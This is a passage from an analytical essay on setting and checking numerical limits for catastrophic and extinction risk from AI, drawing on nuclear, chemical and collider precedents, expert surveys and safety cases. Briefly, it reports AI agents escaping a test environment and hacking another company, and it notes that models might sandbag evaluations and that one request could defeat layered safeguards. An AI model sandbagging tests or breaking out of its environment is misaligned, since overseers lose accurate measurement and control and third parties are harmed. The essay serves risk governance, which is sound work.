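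Biologists handled a similar problem without setting a numerical limit on risk. In 1974, a committee chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers complied. A conference at Asilomar in California then allowed most of the work under strict guidelines and ruled out experiments with highly pathogenic organisms. Berg later recalled that the committee thought the risk was probably small or nil, but nobody could say it was zero. Such rules avoid false precision, but they don't show whether the remaining risk is too high.

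### Russell's 1 in 100 million

The figure most often proposed for AI comes from Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his pre-trial testimony of 2 December 2025 in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Russell testified that the extinction risk people would accept as reasonable "would be closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He also said the risk should be no worse than that from asteroids and similar background hazards, which is consistent with his figure.

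In an interview by Damian Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell gives a wider range and a different argument. He takes 1 in 10 million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, and infers that the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

Both steps of the nuclear argument are questionable. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports Russell saying that European nuclear plants have to keep their failure risk below 1 in 10 million a year. But the NRC's 1982 proposal for a large core melt was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is 1,000 times looser. Starting from the NRC's figure, the same reasoning would permit an extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million.

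The reduction by a factor of 10 to 100 is also far too small to reflect the difference in severity. If a meltdown killed 8,000 people, extinction would kill a million times as many, so a limit inversely proportional to deaths would be 10⁻¹³ a year. Russell's range is better understood as based on a judgement that extinction should be much rarer than the worst industrial accidents, and on a comparison with asteroids.

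His statements about how far AI exceeds the limit show why it matters whether risk is measured per year or in total. He told Whitworth that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, and in New Delhi he said 10 to 50 million times. Dividing a 10% chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million, the looser end of his range, gives 10 million. But the 10% is a total and the limit is yearly. If the 10% is spread over a century, the yearly risk is about 0.1%, which is 100,000 times the looser limit and a million times the stricter one.

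In remarks to NDTV, Russell urged governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, not just extinction. His own figure covers only extinction.

### Pricing a chance of extinction

None of these methods asks directly what a particular technology is worth. Cost-benefit analysis does. Suppose a regulator values preventing one death at $10 million. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in a million then costs:

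8 billion lives × $10 million × 1/1,000,000 = $80 billion a year

A technology with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone would have to bring net benefits of more than $80 billion a year, or $10 for each person alive, to justify the risk. More generally, the acceptable yearly risk is the yearly benefit divided by $80 quadrillion, the total value of all human lives under this method.

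The extinction scenario in the four-scenario example has a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, so it costs $8 billion a year. All four scenarios together cost about $9.1 billion a year. The permitted risk would cost $800 million a year at Russell's looser level and $80 a year for the whole world at Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵. Anyone who accepts both Kent's limit and a price of $10 million per life would have to forbid a life-saving technology over an expected loss of little more than $80 a year.

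By the same arithmetic, safety research looks valuable. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) notes that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. At $10 million each, those lives are worth more than $80 trillion.

A price per life comes from people's choices about small risks. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, employers pay $10 million for each expected death. This doesn't mean any of them would accept certain death for $10 million. Pricing risk this way is therefore reasonable when each person faces a one-in-a-million risk, priced at $10, but unreliable when each faces a 10% risk, priced at $1 million.

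The price put on a life is also a choice. People in poorer countries can pay less to reduce a risk, so using their actual willingness to pay would lower the average price. At an average of $1 million per life, the cost of a 1 in a million risk falls from $80 billion to $8 billion. A regulator can avoid this by using one price for everybody, but then the figure no longer describes what people would pay.

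### Trading growth for survival

When the possible gains and losses are very large, economists compare whole futures instead of multiplying by a fixed price. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by Stanford economist Charles Jones, does this for AI. In its basic model, each year of using AI makes people richer but also carries a chance of extinction. A planner acting for everyone decides how long to keep using it.

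The calculation needs a utility function, which gives the value of a year of life at each level of consumption. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's, and let death have a value of 0. At $10 million a life, someone with 40 years left values each year at $250,000. If that person consumes $50,000 a year, a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption, so the value at c = 1 is 5. A suitable function is:

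u(c) = 5 + ln c, if γ = 1

u(c) = 5 + (1 − c¹⁻ᵞ) / (γ − 1), if γ is greater than 1

The parameter γ measures risk aversion by how quickly extra consumption loses its value as consumption rises. After a tenfold rise in consumption, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much as before if γ is 1, a hundredth if γ is 2 and a thousandth if γ is 3.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and that both effects end when the planner stops using it. After T years, consumption is e^(0.1T) and the chance of survival is e^(−0.01T). The planner chooses T to maximize the chance of survival times the utility of consumption, u(c). Another year of using AI is worthwhile as long as the value of 10% more consumption exceeds the expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction. The planner therefore stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

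| Risk aversion, γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Extinction risk accepted | Highest one-off risk for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 148 times today's | 39% | Anything below 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.8 times today's | 6% | 17% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.4 times today's | 3% | 9% |

The accepted risk changes so much because, as people get richer, additional wealth adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. With γ = 1, this happens slowly, and the planner runs the risk for half a century, compared with about three years when γ = 3.

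The last column shows that γ also matters in a single gamble between extinction and unlimited wealth for everybody. If γ is 1, utility has no upper bound, so enough wealth can justify almost any risk. If γ is 2, u(c) can never exceed 6, so the planner will accept an extinction risk of at most 1 − 5/6, or about 17%, however rich the survivors become.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, extend this approach to several futures in which AI takes over most decisions. In the best one, an AI whose goals match humanity's interests runs a fully automated economy that could grow by 20% to 30% a year. In others, an AI with different goals causes extinction, either immediately or later, after gaining a new ability. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a planner would accept for faster growth and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk.

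With realistic risk aversion, the planner in the model would pay a great deal to lower the risk, and might refuse to develop the technology at all if some danger remained. Only unbounded utility can reverse that refusal, and the planner would still pay heavily for safety. The paper acknowledges that its model of risk is incomplete because it leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people.

A few percent is still an enormous risk by the standards of industrial safety. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, arrived at a similar number without a model. AI Impacts quotes him as saying that he might accept a risk as high as 2% if the reward were the answers to humanity's greatest questions. A 2% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

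### Waiting, future people and who gains

The basic model makes the planner choose between using AI and giving it up, but there may be a third option, which is to wait while research reduces the risk. Suppose AI would raise consumption tenfold, so that with γ = 2 the value of a year rises from 5 to 5.9. Over 100 years, never using AI gives 100 × 5 = 500, while using it now with a 10% chance of extinction gives 0.9 × 100 × 5.9 = 531. But if ten years of research would cut the risk to 1%, waiting gives 10 × 5 + 0.99 × 90 × 5.9, or about 576. So a risk can be unacceptable even when taking it is better than never using AI, because a safer option exists.

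Whether counting future people changes the accepted risk depends on whether people could become rich without AI. If AI is the only way, counting more generations increases the gains and the losses in the same proportion, and the accepted risk stays the same. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would also raise consumption tenfold in about 116 years, so AI would mainly make people rich sooner.

If AI brings the tenfold rise forward by 100 years for a constant population, the gain is 100 × 0.9 = 90, however long humanity lasts, but the loss from extinction grows with the length of the future it destroys. The highest acceptable one-off risk is therefore 15% for a planner who looks 100 years ahead, 1.5% for one who looks 1,000 years ahead and 1 in 65,000 for one who looks a million years ahead. The planner's time horizon can affect the acceptable risk more than γ does.

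Using an average person also obscures how the gains are distributed. If the owners of AI companies receive most of the new wealth, someone whose income doesn't change has no financial reason to accept even a small risk. But someone who expected better health from AI to double their remaining years might accept a risk of up to 50% even with no extra income, though they would probably accept much less if they cared about their grandchildren.

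### The figures side by side

Some of these figures are yearly and others apply once. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023), which compares AI with other dangers, groups estimates into risks over 50 years, over 10 years and per event, because an asteroid strike has a yearly chance while the creation of a new technology is a single event. The last column below assumes that risk stays at the yearly limit for 50 years, and it leaves one-off figures unchanged.

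| Basis | Extinction risk | Unit | Total over 50 years, or once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth model, γ = 1 | 39% | Whole period of use | 39% |
| Growth model, γ = 3 | 3% | Whole period of use | 3% |
| Aaronson | 2% | Once | 2% |
| Starr's upper bound | 1 in 10,000 | Yearly | 1 in 200 |
| $10 million a life, benefits of $80 billion a year | 1 in a million | Yearly | 1 in 20,000 |
| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in a million | Once | 3 in a million |
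| Starr's design target | 1 in 100 million | Yearly | 1 in 2 million |
| Large asteroid impacts | 1 in 100 million | Yearly | 1 in 2 million |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Yearly | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 20 million |
| CERN bound for the collider | 2 in 100 million | Once, for ten years of operation | 2 in 100 million |
| British line, extended | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | Yearly | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
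| Kent, living people only | 10⁻¹⁵ | Yearly | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Kent, with future people | 10⁻²² | Yearly | 5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Dutch line, extended | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | Yearly | 8 × 10⁻²² |

Much of the spread depends on whether a limit applies to each person's risk or to total deaths. Starr's figures cap one person's risk, so they apply to extinction unchanged. Kent's figure and the launch limit cap the deaths a whole activity may cause, so a regulator has to divide them by the billions of people at risk to get a limit on the probability of extinction. Two equally cautious regulators could therefore differ by nearly ten orders of magnitude if they started from different kinds of limit.

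The growth models are at the top because they assume that AI will make everyone rich, while Kent was judging a physics experiment. Counting future people accounts for a factor of 10 million between Kent's two levels, assuming that a population of 10 billion lasts until the Sun destroys the Earth. The gap between the British and Dutch lines comes mainly from their different slopes.

Changing the unit matters less than any of these, but it can still change whether a risk is acceptable. The four-scenario release has an extinction risk of 1 in 10 million a year. Its first-year risk is well below Compton's one-off figure of 3 in a million, but its cumulative risk reaches that figure after 30 years. Its annual risk is 10 to 100 times the levels in Russell's range and 100 million times Kent's looser level. The release would pass a cost-benefit test if its benefits were worth more than about $9.1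 billion a year.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that some AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 20%. That would exceed every level in the table except the first, which requires a planner with little risk aversion, gains that everyone shares and no safer way to obtain them later. A company releasing a model can't assume any of these conditions. The strictest levels, Kent's and the extended lines, would forbid almost anything with a conceivable extinction risk, whatever its benefits.

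A yearly limit between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion avoids both extremes, and the choice within that range depends on the benefits and on how much weight the regulator gives to future people. The cost-benefit figure of 1 in a million includes only people alive today. If the next 1,000 years count in full, as in the earlier example with 108 billion lives at stake, the same $80 billion of benefits would justify a risk of only about 1 in 13.5 million a year. A regulator could defend Russell's 1 in 100 million on these grounds only by expecting smaller benefits, looking further ahead or believing that waiting would make the technology safer.

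## Judging whether the limit is met

A regulator that has chosen a yearly risk limit, such as 1 in a million, still has to decide whether a particular model meets it. At a chemical plant, most of the evidence comes from records of failed valves and pumps. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the regulator has only a clean record and people's arguments about the future, and neither easily supports a number as low as 1 in a million.

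### What a clean record can show

Suppose an event has the same probability p every year, and n independent years pass without it. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often set an upper bound on p by finding the value that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

Thirty years without a catastrophe put an upper bound of about 1 in 10 on the annual risk, because at any higher risk there would have been less than a 5% chance of going that long without one. Showing that the risk is below 1 in a million a year would take about 3 million years without a catastrophe, and showing that it meets the looser of Russell's limits, 1 in 100 million a year, would take about 300 million.

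Industries shorten the wait by pooling their records. HSE's cap of 1 in 5,000 a year would take 15,000 years to confirm at one chemical works, but 1,000 similar works would supply those years in 15. Pooling assumes that the works fail independently, and copies of an AI model don't, because they share every flaw. If a model holds a billion conversations a day for 1,000 days without causing a catastrophe, the bound is 3 in a trillion per conversation. At 365 billion conversations a year, that still allows about one catastrophe a year, because the record covers less than three years, however many conversations it contains.

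Developers also replace their models often. Four years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of only 53% on the annual risk, and they provide little evidence about a new model with abilities that the earlier ones lacked.

Engineers can avoid running millions of trials by testing parts separately. If a plant releases gas only when two valves both fail, and each fails independently once in 1,000 uses, the release happens once in a million uses. About 3,000 trials without a failure would support the figure for each valve, instead of 3 million for the pair. But if the valves can fail from a shared cause, such as a fire that disables both once in 10,000 uses, the release rate is slightly above 1 in 10,000. A developer that relies on two safeguards for an AI model faces the same problem, since one cleverly worded request might get past both.

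### When the argument itself may be wrong

Without a long record, a very low estimate has to rest on an argument, and arguments contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the effect. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound, and read the vertical bar as "given that":

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

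A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that probability is 1 in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. Multiplying the last two numbers gives 1 in a million, and the case where the argument is sound adds almost nothing. The overall risk is therefore about 1 in a million, which is 1,000 times the report's figure.

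Making the report's figure smaller would hardly change the answer. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. With the same two chances of 1 in 1,000, even a figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ supports an overall risk estimate no lower than about 1 in a million.

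A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is a low estimate for most arguments. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Journals fail to retract many flawed papers, so the rate of serious error is probably higher. An argument can go wrong in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, or in the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

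The Brookhaven collider's safety case had a flaw too. One of its main arguments took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that something is wrong. The operators had run the collider for five years, relying on this argument, when Tegmark and Bostrom found the flaw. The argument treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies under cosmic rays as evidence of safety, but observers can exist only where their planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Their corrected bound on the risk was below 10⁻¹² a year, lower than the original, so the collider was probably as safe as its operators had thought.

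Someone who stops believing a safety argument returns to the risk estimate they would have made without it. So an argument with a 1% chance of being wrong can lower a person's estimate by a factor of 100 at most. If a regulator would otherwise put the extinction risk from AI at 1 in 1,000 a year, the argument can lower that estimate to 1 in 100,000 at best, which is still above any limit between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion.

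A second, independent argument can lower the regulator's estimate further. If it also has a 1% chance of being wrong and shares no assumptions with the first, both fail only once in 10,000 cases, and the estimate falls to 1 in 10 million. The physicists who assessed the risk from black holes at CERN worked this way. They argued that any black hole would evaporate, that a black hole would have to shed its electric charge to be dangerous and one that didn't evaporate couldn't do so, and that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Two safety arguments for an AI model would offer less protection if both relied on the same test results.

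Critics object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism links dropping a pencil to a disaster, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate of 1 in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

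Errors in the argument matter much less when the limit is looser. If a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a pandemic, the same two chances of 1 in 1,000 multiply to 1 in a million, which raises the estimate by only 1%. A regulator can therefore check compliance more credibly for a limit on events that kill a million people than for a limit on extinction.

### What 272 experts estimated

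Researchers can estimate the probability of such events by asking many specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030.

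If organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figure was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards, all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%:

| Risk | Chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, with safeguards |
|---|---|
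| Dangerous capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 11% |

"Catastrophic" covers more than deaths here. The scale has ten areas of harm, and an outcome can reach the top level by killing more than a million people, causing more than $100 billion of financial loss, or producing harms such as a total surveillance state or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a one in five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do damage that "could kill millions". The study doesn't show how much of that one in five involves any deaths, though a reader could easily take it as a forecast of them.

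So nobody can place these figures on an F-N graph. The 21.5% over five years is about 4.7% a year, if the yearly risk is constant. If every such outcome killed a million people, that would be about 470 times a cap of 1 in 10,000 a year. If only one in 1,000 did, the frequency of such deadly outcomes would be about 1 in 21,000 a year, within the cap.

The figures can't be added together either. Eighteen risks of at least 10% would total at least 180%, and a probability can't exceed 100%. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. One catastrophe could make others more likely. In its press release, the team warns against combining the figures (GlobeNewswire, 2026). Taken at face value, they imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome is between 21.5% and 100%.

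Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as "intolerable". They cite the dam safety guidelines of two American agencies, the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers. A 10% chance of a million deaths would certainly be intolerable under those guidelines. But the guidelines mainly concern people drowning downstream, so they are little help in judging a $100 billion loss that kills nobody, or the end of privacy. Saeri and colleagues also call their 10% mark a reference level for comparing risks and "not an objective threshold", so they don't test AI against any particular limit.

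The panel may have been unusually worried. Some of the experts volunteered, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than practised forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much worse event, one that kills 800 million people. Only 34 experts assessed environmental harm. Although the study is good evidence that many specialists expect serious trouble soon, it provides only weak support for any estimate of how often AI will kill a given number of people.

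### Do estimates of extinction carry any information?

Estimates of the chance of extinction vary even more. People in the field call their estimate "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several, and the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* adds one from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament.

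| Source of the estimate | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% to 20% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Human extinction | Within ten years |
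| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | About 3% | Human extinction | This century |

Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, gives no number but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. People disagree partly because "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

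Sceptics want governments to disregard estimates of the chance of extinction by AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because many similar houses have burned, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no comparable record or theory exists for extinction by AI. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes imaginary cardiologists who study the same scans and put the chance of heart failure at anything from 0.1% to 99%, which would lead a patient to conclude that at least some of them had no idea.

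One reply, made in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), is that people have to work with rough and contested probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large trials to draw on when they warned of disaster. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let others track who turns out to be right about AI progress. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer want developers to publish a number, even if it is a guess, so that critics can challenge it and the developers can update it.

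Forecasters are easier to hold accountable for predictions that can be checked within a few years than for predictions of extinction, which nobody would survive to check. The sceptics are right that a regulator can learn very little from the difference between 3% and 20%, but that difference hardly matters for judging whether a limit is met, because even the lower estimate is far above the limit. A 3% chance over 75 years is about 1 in 2,500 a year, which is 400 times a limit of 1 in a million a year. To meet that limit, an estimate for the whole period would have to be below about 1 in 13,000.

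The objection also applies to low estimates. If nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, no developer can show that the risk from its model is below 1 in a million. The regulator then has to decide who bears the burden of proof, and it can't base that decision on a forecast.

### Ways to decide without a reliable number

A regulator can ask for an upper bound on the risk instead of a best guess. If an estimate could be ten times too low, a developer would need a best guess of 1 in 100,000 a year or less to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. This gives the developer a reason to gather better evidence, because less uncertainty makes the limit easier to meet. But choosing cautious values for each input isn't enough, because the calculation can still leave out an entire way that a catastrophe could happen.

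Breaking a scenario into steps makes the bound easier to dispute. In Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the method comes from nuclear power and aviation, where analysts trace each accident from its first cause to its consequences. For AI, experts would estimate the steps that testing can't measure. The pandemic in the four-scenario example might break down like this, again with invented numbers:

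| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Groups that try in a year with the model's help | 2 |
| Chance that a group gets a workable design | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that it then makes the pathogen | 1 in 20 |
| Chance that it then releases the pathogen | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that the outbreak kills a million people | 1 in 10 |
| All steps multiplied | 1 in 10,000 a year |

A biologist can now challenge the third line without judging the others. But multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the five could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 243, or typically about 12 if the errors are unrelated. Each chance also has to be estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded, because a group skilled enough to design a pathogen is more likely than most to be able to make one.

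A developer can use the same table to turn a risk limit into a capability threshold. Suppose a new model would give a workable design to half of the groups instead of a tenth of them. The yearly risk would rise to 5 in 10,000, and the developer's safeguards would have to stop four out of five attempts to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. Campos and colleagues describe this as a three-way relationship, in which the tolerable risk set by a regulator and the ability measured by testers determine how strong the safeguards must be. The developer can do most of this work before training the model, leaving only the measurements for afterwards.

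Those measurements are the weak point in judging whether the limit is met. Collman and colleagues stress that a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out an ability, and a capable model might deliberately underperform. If a developer treats the test score as an upper bound, its safeguards may be too weak for the model's actual abilities.

A safety case brings all of this into one document, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, for instance, required a corporate body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model with certain dangerous abilities. A written argument can still be flawed, so the formula of Ord and colleagues applies here too, but reviewers can more easily see where to look for the flaw. Ord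 and colleagues also suggest having one team make the assessment and a second team try to refute it.

### Near misses as evidence

Smaller accidents happen more often than catastrophes, so they can test a risk estimate when the absence of catastrophes can't. Suppose one analyst expects AI agents to escape a test environment and break into another company once every 100 years, and a second expects it once every two years. If it happens in the first year, the odds that the second analyst is right rather than the first rise by a factor of 50.

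The Los Angeles Times reports that in July 2026 about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models, to solve a problem. An analyst who had judged such an intrusion almost impossible should now distrust the reasoning behind that estimate, including anything it implied about worse events.

Estimating a death toll from an intrusion is much harder. If one escape in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, an escape every year would mean a catastrophe every 1,000 years, but nobody knows whether the ratio is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal consider the incident a poor guide to ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, given the agents impossible tasks and kept them in a badly secured environment. That is a fair reason not to use the incident to estimate the risk from commercial products. But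 if the limit covers development as well as release, these conditions don't excuse the failure, because OpenAI chose them.

Near misses may be most useful for finding dangers that nobody had listed. According to Collman and colleagues, petroleum industry investigators use them to document previously unknown risks, each with a plan to reduce it or a manager's signature accepting it.

### The four-scenario example with uncertain probabilities

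So far, each scenario in the example has had an exact probability. The table applies several limits from the earlier sections to the case where each probability could be ten times lower or higher.

| Limit | All probabilities ten times lower | As estimated | All ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual risk of 1 in a million a year | Met | Met | Exceeded by 14% |
| HSE's cap on events with 50 or more deaths | About 6 times over | 56 times over | About 560 times over |
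| British line at a million deaths | 1,000 times over | 10,000 times over | 100,000 times over |
| Cap of 1 in 10,000 a year at a million deaths | Met | Exceeded by 0.1% | 10 times over |
| Extinction risk of 1 in a million a year | Met | Met | Just met |
| Extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year | Just met | 10 times over | 100 times over |

The release fails HSE's cap and the British line in every column, so a regulator using either can reject it without better estimates. Whether it meets the cap at a million deaths depends entirely on the pandemic estimate, so research on that scenario would be worth funding. The company could also make the pandemic ten times less likely, which would bring even the highest estimate down to about the cap.

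A regulator needs a rule for the rows where the answer varies. One option is to use the average. If the three values are equally likely, the average probability is (0.1 + 1 + 10)/3 = 3.7 times the original estimate, because the high value raises the average much more than the low value reduces it. The release would then cause about 3,400 deaths a year on average and would still meet the individual limit. A stricter option is to require that the limit hold even at the high end, and the release fails that test. Both rules are defensible, but they lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence, so the regulator should choose one before seeing any results.

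A tenfold range may also be too narrow for extinction risk. Suppose the argument behind the estimate of 1 in 10 million has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 a year if the argument were wrong. The total risk is then about 1 in 100,000 a year, 100 times the original estimate, and the release exceeds both the individual limit and the looser extinction limit by a factor of ten.

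### Signs of a bad assessment

The easiest way to get a low estimate of total risk is to leave out a threat. Collman and colleagues found that in early 2025 Anthropic's framework excluded highly persuasive AI from its commitments because the company didn't yet understand the danger well enough. In the same framework, the company promised a convincing case that no unexamined threat carried substantial risk. A poorly understood danger should widen the range of an estimate, but leaving it out narrows the range. Considering only extinction can also leave out scenarios. According to Breakthrough Journal, a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, so a limit on societal risk has to count it.

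Reviewers should be wary of an assessment that lists risks without adding them up, because ten scenarios may each look tolerable while their total exceeds the limit. Collman and colleagues reviewed the frameworks of five AI companies and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards.

A single summary figure can hide the worst possibilities. Suppose nine analysts put a yearly risk at 1 in a million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 100. The median is 1 in a million, but if each analyst is equally likely to be right, the probability is the mean, about 1 in 1,000. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is about 1 in 400,000. *Dissolving AI Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used a geometric mean to estimate a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI system. The ordinary mean and the median of its forecasts were both higher.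 However, a single careless analyst can distort the ordinary mean. If one of the ten answered 50%, it would rise to about 5%. An assessment should therefore show all the answers and the reasons for the extreme ones.

An assessment can also lose credibility if the limit is set after the risk is estimated. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it identifies or analyses any risks. If a company first estimates the pandemic risk at 1 in 10,000 and then announces a limit of 1 in 5,000, the comparison proves nothing, because the company could have chosen a limit above any estimate. Changing the severity line, the period or the baseline after seeing the results has the same effect and is harder to notice. Publishing a dated record of the limit and its definitions before testing begins would let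 outsiders check whether they had changed.

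## Who sets the limit, and what current AI rules specify

A company that publishes its limit before testing a model can't adjust the limit to fit the results. But it can still choose a limit that suits its business, and companies have so far set most of the limits for catastrophic AI risk.

### The case against company limits

Norway's petroleum regulations require each operator to write its own acceptance criteria for major accidents, under a principle of internal control that makes the operator fully responsible for identifying and controlling hazards. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) reject this practice in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*. They use expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, to argue that criteria written by industry won't generally serve society as a whole.

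The four-scenario release illustrates the problem. At $10 million per death, a pandemic that kills a million people costs $10 trillion, so a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 costs society an expected $1 billion a year. If the company is worth $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million a year. A safeguard that halves the probability of the pandemic is worth $500 million a year to society but at most $5 million a year to the company. If the safeguard costs $50 million a year, a company that considers only its own losses won't buy it.

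The gap is wider for extinction. An extinction risk of 1 in 10 million a year costs society $8 billion a year and the company $10,000. The company's managers would die too, and many of them care about strangers, so a real company may be more careful than one that considers only its own financial loss. But competitors and investors push it to take more risk.

Some standard methods for setting criteria also start from the organisation's own interests. Ziosi and colleagues describe one called risk bearing capacity, which is based on how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. This is a sensible way to decide how much money to borrow, but when applied to the risk of a pandemic, it leaves out almost everyone who would be harmed.

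*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares four other dangerous industries: nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, and companies have to show that they meet it. American nuclear operators, for example, have to show that the yearly chance of reactor core damage is below 1 in 10,000.

### Expertise, speed and the missing regulator

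Developers know their models better than any official does, which helps them estimate how likely a catastrophe is but gives them no special authority to decide how many deaths are worth risking. Khlaaf and Myers West report Starr's view that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with quantifying the risk. Starr saw technical experts in decision-making positions as a sign of an autocratic society.

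The two jobs are harder to separate in practice than Starr's rule implies. Someone who knows nothing about AI models might set a limit that no test could help check, or overlook a way that disaster could happen that an engineer would have mentioned. This is a reason to consult developers before setting a limit, but not a reason to let them set it.

A second argument for company limits is that companies can set them faster. The NRC took from 1980 to 1986 to settle its nuclear safety goals, while an AI developer may release several models in one year. But the tolerable frequency of a million deaths doesn't change with each new model, only the capability level at which a model would exceed it. A legislature could therefore fix the risk limit for a decade and leave a regulator or the developers to update the capability thresholds.

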